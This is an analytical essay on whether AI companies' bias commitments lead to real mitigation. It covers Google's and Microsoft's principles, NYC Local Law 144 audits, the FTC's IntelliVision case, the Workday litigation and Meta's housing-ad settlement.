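### Products that companies gave up

Microsoft adopted fairness as one of its AI principles in 2018 and turned the principles into internal rules the next year. On 21 June 2022, it published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard and announced that it would retire several features of its face-analysis service that inferred a person's emotional state, gender, age, and details such as hair and makeup. The features were closed to new customers immediately, and existing customers could use them until 30 June 2023.

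Microsoft said it was changing the service to comply with the Standard, directly crediting a written policy with a change to a product. It gave three reasons for the change concerning emotions: scientists don't agree on what an emotion is, inferences from faces may not hold across regions and groups, and people have a strong interest in privacy.

There was outside pressure in this case too. *Gender Shades* had embarrassed Microsoft in 2018, a major scientific review in 2019 had cast doubt on reading emotions from faces, and the European Commission had proposed rules on emotion recognition in April 2021. Microsoft did not say how much revenue it gave up, so the decision may have cost it little. It kept some of the features for Seeing AI, its app for blind people. Customers who wanted software to guess gender or emotion could still buy it from Amazon.

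Google had done something similar in February 2020, when it told developers that its image-labelling service would stop tagging people as "man" or "woman". It explained that appearance doesn't reveal a person's gender and cited its principle on unfair bias by number. An employee who wanted the change could evidently point to a principle the company had already published. That principle may have led Google to make the change, or Google may only have used it to explain the decision.

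Both decisions help show what Bietti is defending when she objects to "ethics bashing", in which critics treat ethics as nothing more than the boards and self-regulation schemes that companies set up in its name. Microsoft had already fixed most of the errors that *Gender Shades* exposed, so a team that looked only at error rates could have called the problem solved. But whether a company should sell software that guesses strangers' gender at all is a moral question that somebody has to reason about. Bietti's argument requires that this reasoning be free to reach an unwelcome answer, such as not selling the product, but it doesn't require anyone to believe in corporate principles. According to Green, Google's ethics researchers lost that freedom when their paper on language models displeased the company.

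### What happened to Google's principles

If value statements had no effect, companies would lose nothing by dropping them and would have little reason to do so. Google's principles are the best test of this idea because the company has published, cited and rewritten them over eight years.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the first version of the company's AI principles on 7 June 2018. Thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and Google had said a few days earlier that it wouldn't renew it. The document set out seven objectives and named four kinds of AI that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. That October, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit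 its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary certifications. The principles may therefore have cost Google money, though it might not have won the contract anyway.

"Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias" was one of Google's seven objectives. Google admitted that telling fair from unfair bias isn't always simple, and said it would seek to avoid unjust effects on people, particularly effects related to characteristics such as race, gender, income and sexual orientation.

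On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its AI Principles. The new version dropped the list of AI that the company would not pursue and the list of sensitive characteristics, and it mentions unfair bias only at the end of a longer sentence. Google's leaders cited global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. The company's page still has the 2025 wording on bias.

The revision weakened the promise on bias less than one might think. The 2018 text named the people it was meant to protect but no activity. The current text names activities, such as testing, but doesn't say whom they should protect. Neither gives a measure or a limit. The prohibitions on weapons and surveillance were much more definite, and Google removed them, which suggests that they had been constraining the company or that it expected them to. By the same reasoning, it is a little discouraging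 that Google kept the phrase about unfair bias, since a company risks little by retaining a promise that no test result could contradict.

There is no documented change in how Google tests its products for bias since the revision. The little evidence on results offers some reassurance, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models in Vohra and Ravikiran's name-swapping tests. But nobody outside Google knows what the company measured before or after February 2025.

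Other AI developers have also been revising their commitments, according to a review reported in Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The review covers safety protocols, not bias.

### Counting words at OpenAI

A company can also gradually say less about a subject in public without retracting any earlier statement. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) looked for this at OpenAI in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*. They collected 424 articles published on the company's website between December 2015 and July 2025, counted how often 75 groups of related words appeared each year, and read every article that mentioned ethics.

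Only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8%) used "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. In 2024, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times and "ethics" 7 times. The word was more common in research publications that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote, appearing in 31 of 180, and two of the three papers that used it most had outside co-authors. The researchers conclude that OpenAI treated ethics as part of safety, pushed questions of justice aside and engaged in significant ethics washing.

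The counts partly support this. Safety clearly dominates, and Wilfley and colleagues found that terms such as bias and discrimination rarely appeared alongside "ethics". They also write that OpenAI increasingly omits the vocabulary of ethics, but their figures don't show a decline. The word didn't appear from 2015 to 2018 and peaked in 2024, though OpenAI seems never to have used it much.

Word counts can also mislead. Uses of "policy" surged to 143 in 2017 because, in reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a program chooses its actions. And a developer can do a great deal about bias without writing "ethics". OpenAI's example of Mike's and Maria's identical proofs is a specific promise of equal treatment that doesn't need the word. The study measured only language, and its authors call for research on how such statements correspond with technical practice. A charge of ethics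 washing needs evidence about that practice too.

### Closing the teams

Cutting the staff who look for bias changes what a company does about bias, or at least what it is able to do. Several large companies broke up ethics teams between 2022 and 2024, mostly during wider layoffs and the rush to release generative AI.

| Team | Date | What happened | What the company kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | September 2022 | Disbanded | Other staff working on responsible AI |
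| Twitter, machine learning ethics | November 2022 | Nearly everyone dismissed | No comparable team |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | March 2023 | Last seven members laid off, from about 30 in 2020 | Its Office of Responsible AI |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Split up, with most members moved to generative AI | The staff, in other teams |
| Google, Responsible Innovation | January 2024 | Split up | Reviews under the AI Principles |

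Twitter's ethics team is the clearest loss, because the public had seen its work. In September 2020, users noticed that Twitter's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces. The company replied that it had tested the software before release and found no racial or gender bias. The ethics team ran a larger test and reported in May 2021 that the software favoured women over men by 8% and white people over Black people by 4%. Twitter largely stopped using the software and showed whole photos instead. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and the team was gone within days. Twitter, now X, doesn't appear to have published a comparable test since.

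Microsoft's case is more ambiguous. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording in which an executive told the Ethics and Society team in 2022 that senior leaders wanted OpenAI's models in customers' hands very quickly. The team had helped designers turn the company's principles into product decisions, which is where ethics workers say they are most useful. But Microsoft kept the office that writes its rules, and reported that the number of people working on responsible AI grew from 350 to more than 400 over the following year. The published figures don't show whether the company moved the team's work to other people or kept its written rules but lost the team's influence on products.

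*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) argues for the second possibility across the industry. It compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using company documents, public statements and journalism. It uses "ethics suppression" to mean oversight that still exists on paper but has little effect on decisions, because release schedules shorten and reviewers lack the power to stop a product. The paper found visible ethics structures at all four companies and no open rejection of ethics, but concludes that competition weakened those structures from within.

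That matches what ethics workers told interviewers, but this study can't confirm it. The paper covers only companies chosen because they had faced both strong competition and a public controversy, so it can't compare them with companies that had no competition. It includes no interviews and no measurements of bias in any product. The paper acknowledges that conflict was less visible at Microsoft, but still counts the company as an example of the risk because it too was under pressure to deploy, a criterion that almost any large AI developer would meet.

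### The retreat from diversity programmes

Technology companies also began to withdraw statements about the diversity of their own workforces. Meta ended its main diversity programmes in January 2025. Google dropped its hiring targets for underrepresented groups the next month, shortly after President Trump ordered federal contractors to certify that they ran no illegal diversity programmes. Google, Meta and Microsoft all stopped publishing their annual workforce figures that year.

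Losing the figures matters more than losing the slogans, because outsiders can no longer check whether hiring has changed. The effect on bias in products is harder to predict. Cowgill and colleagues found no sign that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code, so a less diverse team wouldn't necessarily build a worse hiring screen, though the team might be slower to notice who is missing from the data. A company also keeps its legal duties when it ends its programmes. A settlement still required Meta to reduce bias in how it delivered housing adverts.

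The speed of the retreat suggests that many companies kept these statements only while they brought political approval. When the statements became a political risk instead, companies removed them. A company would have had this reason to drop a statement whether or not it had ever changed anyone's conduct, which seriously weakens withdrawal as a test of whether the statement led to real mitigation.

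### What one large customer asks for

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, a neutral model does not favour "dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The faults it lists in models that do include manipulating racial or sexual representation in their outputs, using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and discriminating on the basis of race or sex.

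The order refers to a real failure. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, with the wrong race or sex, and Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. The company explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and hadn't allowed for requests where a range made no sense. This was an attempt at mitigation that went wrong. Testing the model on historical requests would probably have caught the fault before release.

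The order applies only to what the government buys, and it doesn't forbid developers from testing for bias. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to ask vendors for documentation. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract and may have to pay for removing its model. If a developer sells the same model to everyone, a requirement from one large customer can easily affect what the others get.

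How far it has done so is unknown. The name-swapping tests from 2026 don't show a return to favouring white names, and a model that treats identical applications alike should satisfy the order. It is less certain that removing a penalty for long commutes would. A developer could argue that the change makes the model more accurate about who can do the job, but might worry that a federal customer would see it as an attempt to manage racial outcomes. There appears to be no documented case of a developer abandoning a repair for that reason, though such a decision would be unlikely to leave a public record.

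## Can audits and laws hold companies to their word?

Google could delete its promise not to pursue AI for weapons because nobody else had the power to enforce it. A company can't delete a law, and a law can require test results instead of a statement of intent. New York City was the first government to require such results for commercial hiring software, but few employers have published any.

### New York City's Local Law 144

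New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their websites and notify candidates. The audit must report impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023 and can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day.

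The law doesn't forbid biased tools. Under it, an employer whose audit finds an impact ratio of 0.60 can publish that figure and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city expected publication to lead applicants to avoid biased employers and employers to look for fairer tools.

That requires applicants to find the audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. One student reported finding nothing "despite the company claiming they value diversity, equity, and inclusion".

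Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, so the figures don't show that 95% of these employers broke it. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. A recruiter who says she gives the software's score the same weight as an interview is outside the law, and an applicant has no way to check whether she does. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

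Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. Only some of the possible explanations would be violations. The employer may use no such tool, or may never have heard of the law. It may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have commissioned an audit and kept the result private, sent its notices by email, or posted everything on a page that is hard to find.

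Null compliance also makes progress impossible to track. If the number of published audits doubled, more employers might be obeying the law, or more might be using the software. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using the software for New York jobs but still used it elsewhere. The law changed that employer's practice, but nobody knows whether people treated its New York applicants more fairly than the software would have.

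An employer with a bad audit result may find it cheaper to break the law than to publish evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. The largest fine for one violation lasting a full year is $547,500, and a lawsuit could cost much more. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.80 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. The published audits therefore probably show better results than the full set of audits would.

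### How the city enforced it

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published report 2024-N-6 on the city's first two years of enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results.

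All 32 companies in the review had published something, so it left out employers that had published nothing. The city relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and it received very few. When state auditors tested the complaints process by calling the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls never reached the right department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The city replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations. Under null compliance, though, such evidence won't appear unless somebody with legal powers looks for it. The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or investigate all 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so benefits when employers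 expect tougher enforcement, but their account matches the law firms' accounts.

The department has since become more aggressive under Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. But most of the department's recent initiatives concern prices and subscriptions. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a fine under Local Law 144.

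### Audits that say little about bias

An audit can become a symbolic structure like the policies Edelman studied. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.80.

That could still be consistent with Wright and colleagues, who found only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) below 0.80. Those ratios came from just 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio independently has a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.80, a report with 30 ratios has about a 50% chance of containing at least one. An employer could quote the 2.3% and a critic the 50% to describe much the same results.

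A bigger problem is that many of the ratios don't measure how the tool treats real applicants. If an employer has too little data of its own, the law allows the auditor to use test data. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function. Random scores give every group similar results however biased the software is, so that audit could not have detected bias.

The law's measure can also miss disparities in who gets interviewed. For tools that score people, the audit compares how many in each group score above the median, but an employer may interview only the top 10%. Imagine 100 applicants from each of two groups, with 50 in each group above the median. The audit reports a ratio of 1.00, meaning the groups do equally well. If the 20 highest scorers are 14 people from group A and 6 from group B, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.43.

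Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same software. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from HireVue seemed to share some of the same results. Someone applying to JetBlue therefore can't tell how the software treats JetBlue's applicants. Combining data also hid the differences between jobs at pymetrics.

Missing data make the ratios even less certain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants hadn't given their race or sex, and in several audits they far outnumbered those who had. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change a group's selection rate. If *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group passed, and another *x* applicants gave no information, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). The rate is lowest if all *x* applicants belonged to the group and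 failed, and highest if they all belonged to it and passed.

In the earlier hiring example, the repaired screen passed 150 of 500 applicants from group A and 120 of 500 from group B, a ratio of 0.80. Suppose 200 more people applied without stating their group. Group B's selection rate could be anywhere from 17% to 46%, and dividing by group A's 30% gives a ratio between 0.57 and 1.52. The researchers acknowledge that these are extreme cases. Allowing for such extremes, 70% of the ratios in the audits could really have been below 0.80. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28%.

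Companies still drew firm conclusions. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

### Who pays the auditor, and who acts on the result

The client usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories hired their own auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely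 to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

The Gujarat experiment studied audits of factory pollution, not hiring software, and the state had legal limits that its regulator could enforce. But the experiment changed only how the audits worked, which makes it stronger evidence than any of the studies of bias audits. A city could copy the arrangement by charging employers a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

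An honest audit can still mislead if its scope is narrow. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, reports an audit of pymetrics. The company funded the audit, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper. The audit checked whether the company's software carried out its fairness tests as the company described, and found that it did. This check couldn't rule out the shortfalls that Bommasani and colleagues later found among real applicants.

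Even a thorough audit does not reduce bias if the client ignores it. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people involved in AI audits and interviewed ten. Auditors said clients did not have to follow their recommendations because nobody had the power to enforce them. The paper called for compulsory independent audits against clear standards, with the main findings made public. Local Law 144 requires an audit and a public summary but sets no standard for the result, so a client can ignore the auditor's most important recommendation and still comply.

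Management certificates have the same weakness. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers who is responsible for an organisation's AI, how staff assess its risks and effects on people, and how they correct mistakes. An outside certifier checks these arrangements every year, but the standard sets no maximum difference between groups. A vendor that followed its own procedures could find a ratio of 0.60, record the risk, accept it and keep its certificate.

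The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. It can also leave out any of the standard's recommended controls, but must give reasons. A customer who sees only the logo won't know what the company chose.

Such a certificate is still worth more than a page of principles. Ethics workers complained in interviews that nobody was clearly responsible for bias and that reviews came too late, and a certified company has to address both problems. But it can still follow the required procedures without reducing bias, which is known as means–ends decoupling. There appears to be no study comparing bias in the products of certified and uncertified companies.

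### When a claim of fairness is legally deceptive

US consumer law bans deceptive claims, and the FTC can act against a company without proving that it meant to deceive anyone. The FTC only has to show that the claim would probably mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their decision. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes it. Legal deception is therefore easier to establish than the deception that critics allege, which requires that the company knew about the gap between what it said and what it did.

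In December 2024 the FTC used this power against IntelliVision, whose face recognition software was used in home security products. The company had advertised the software as free of gender and racial bias and claimed to have trained it on millions of faces. According to the FTC, it had used images of about 100,000 people, along with altered copies of those images. Government tests had found that the software's error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. Under the settlement, the company may not misrepresent how accurate its software is for different groups and must have reliable tests to support any claim about that accuracy.

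Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman the following month, supported the case but didn't accept that software is biased whenever its error rates differ between groups. Vague wording made IntelliVision's position worse because, in his view, the company had used the word "bias" without defining it and so needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation.

Vague wording usually protects companies, because courts distinguish between facts and aspirations. When Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after breaking the company's code of conduct, shareholders sued, arguing that the code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, partly because such a code expresses what a company hopes for, not what is true. That case concerned investors, not customers, but a lawyer would probably also advise a company to write its AI principles as aspirations.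 Microsoft's "AI systems should treat all people fairly" is less risky than a claim like "Our software has no racial bias" because it is very hard to prove false.

Deception law by itself therefore does little to reduce bias. IntelliVision's settlement included no fine and didn't require fairer software, so the company could comply by deleting the claim. Penalizing companies only for broken promises encourages them to promise less.

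### Liability for the result

Discrimination law applies whatever a company has promised. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says its screening tools kept him out of more than 100 jobs, as Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*. For most of his claims, he doesn't have to show that anyone meant to discriminate, because in US law a hiring practice can be illegal for its effects if the employer can't justify it as necessary for the job.

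Workday's main defence was that employers make the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent when its software does part of their screening. Any vendor that might have to pay for biased results has a reason to look for them before a customer does. In May 2025 the judge also allowed older applicants to pursue the age claim as a group, and in June 2026 she ruled that claims under California law could proceed, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

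No court has yet decided whether Workday's hiring software discriminated. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's latest filings, from 10 November. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. Employers choose whether to switch these features on, and applicants reported the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had done so and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

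That comparison covers only applicants who joined a lawsuit because they hadn't been hired, so they could be expected to report rejections from both kinds of employer. It would be very useful if it covered everyone who applied. A better test would compare selection rates by age at the 112 employers with those at the other 500. But Workday says that the records it handed over contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age for that reason. Without ages nobody can calculate an impact ratio, so a company that never collects them is harder to sue. The judge will hear arguments on 9 March 2027 about whether the applicants can continue as a group.

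In June 2025, a few weeks after the ruling on the age claim, Workday announced that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The certificate may show that the company manages its AI carefully, but it can't help the judge decide whether older applicants got lower scores.

Applicants now depend more on private lawsuits like Mobley's. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, moved to close the ones it had. This also weakens Local Law 144, because fear of a federal investigation was one reason a company might have been uncomfortable publishing a ratio of 0.60.

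### Meta's housing adverts

The best-documented case of a law changing a technology product concerns Meta. In June 2022 the US Justice Department accused the company of discriminating in showing housing adverts. Even if an advertiser targeted everyone in a city, Meta's software predicted who would respond and could show the advert mostly to one race or sex. Meta settled the same day. The fine was only $115,054, the legal maximum, but the company also agreed to build a new system for delivering these adverts and to let an outside reviewer check it.

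The settlement used a measure called variance, which is roughly the difference in demographic makeup between the people who could have seen an advert and those who did. If half of the eligible audience are women and women get 58% of the views, the variance is 8%. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of housing adverts by sex, and for 81.0% by estimated race or ethnicity. The targets excluded adverts with very few views. Meta doesn't ask users their race, so it estimates the racial mix of an audience from surnames and postcodes, and adds noise to protect privacy.

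The consulting firm Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, reported that Meta met the targets. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), an independent study that ran its own adverts, confirmed that the new system reduces variance. But the system also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people.

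They also identified weaknesses in the settlement's measure. It counts views, not people, so ten views by one woman count the same as one view each by ten women. Meta could also reduce the variance by showing adverts to fewer people. If 600 white users and 300 Black users see an advert aimed equally at both groups, the variance is about 17%. Cutting the white audience to 300 reduces the variance to zero without showing the advert to any more Black users.

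Even so, Meta changed a profitable product and met a numerical limit that somebody else checked. No company described so far has done this because of a value statement. Meta had been under pressure for years and had already settled with civil rights groups in 2019 over how advertisers could choose their audiences. The remaining bias was in its own software for delivering ads. Both the court's supervision and Meta's obligation under the settlement to meet the targets were due to end in June 2026.

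### Duties that have been postponed

The two best-known laws that would require companies to look for bias in hiring software were not in force in December 2026. The European Union's AI Act classes such software as high-risk and will require its makers to examine the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, take steps to prevent and reduce them, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in May EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

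The Act avoids one of New York's mistakes by relying much less on an employer's account of how much weight it gives the score. A maker can sometimes argue that its system isn't high-risk, but not if the system profiles people, as a tool that ranks applicants does. But the Act doesn't set a maximum difference between groups, and makers of hiring software can assess their own compliance. Much will depend on the technical standards meant to spell out the duties, and delays to those standards were a main reason for the postponement.

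Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state delayed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops that duty and mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated system is involved, explain decisions that go against them and offer human review. These rights could help an individual applicant, but an explanation of one rejection doesn't show whether the software rejects her group more often, and the law no longer requires the company to check.

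Opponents of Colorado's first law objected to its effect on accuracy as well as its cost. In a December 2025 order, Trump argued that the law might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on different groups. That could happen if a group's lower scores were accurate. In the commute example, though, removing the penalty wouldn't make any statement about an applicant less true.

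Illinois has gone further than either. Since 1 January 2026, its civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). The law also bans using zip codes as a stand-in for race or other protected characteristics. An employer whose AI penalizes long commutes could still be liable for a discriminatory effect, even if the AI doesn't use zip codes. Illinois doesn't require a bias audit, so the law can do little about a discriminatory effect until someone discovers it.

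Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell applicants about automated tools and lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing. Allowing this evidence could encourage companies to test, but judges might also give them credit for running a test without asking what it showed, repeating the pattern Edelman found with diversity programmes.

### What makes a commitment checkable

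These cases suggest five things to look for in a promise about bias: a named measure with a limit, results for each group, someone with the authority to stop a release, access for outsiders, and a penalty. A hiring-software vendor quoted by Gerchick and colleagues said its bias audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The table compares that statement with Local Law 144 and Meta's settlement on all five points.

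| Feature | The vendor's statement | Local Law 144 | Meta's settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure and limit | No measure, and an implied limit of zero | Impact ratio, with no limit | Variance of at most 10% for a set share of adverts |
| Results by group | None in the statement | Yes, but auditors may leave out groups under 2% of the data | By sex and estimated race |
| Authority to stop a release | None mentioned | Employers can't use an unaudited tool, but can use a biased one | The Justice Department had to approve the new system |
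| Outside access | An auditor, but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group | An auditor whom the employer chooses | An independent reviewer |
| Penalty | None in the statement, though a false claim could be illegal | Fines for a missing audit, not for bias | The government could return to court |

The vendor's sentence is no easier to check than Google's promise to avoid unfair bias, though it sounds stronger. It doesn't define bias, and no audit of impact ratios could show that software is free of every kind of bias. After the IntelliVision case, the vendor would be wise to remove the sentence, but customers would learn more if the vendor rewrote it instead.

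A checkable version could say that in every job with at least 500 applicants from each group, the impact ratio in actual use will be at least 0.80. The minimum is needed because chance alone can push the ratio below 0.80 when there are few applicants. If two groups have the same 30% chance of passing, this happens about 30% of the time with 100 applicants from each group, and about 2% of the time with 500. For jobs with fewer applicants, the vendor would have to combine several years of applications. It would also have to publish every ratio, along with the number of people who hadn't stated their group.

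The promise would also name the person who can withdraw a model that fails to meet the limit, and let researchers the vendor doesn't pay check the records. As a penalty, the vendor could refund its customers, but that wouldn't help the applicants it had wrongly rejected unless it also reviewed their applications again.

Few vendors will volunteer for this, because each detail makes it easier to prove them wrong. But a large employer could put the same terms in its contract, and would have good reason to if it might be liable for the results. It should also ask for evidence that the people the software selects can do the job.
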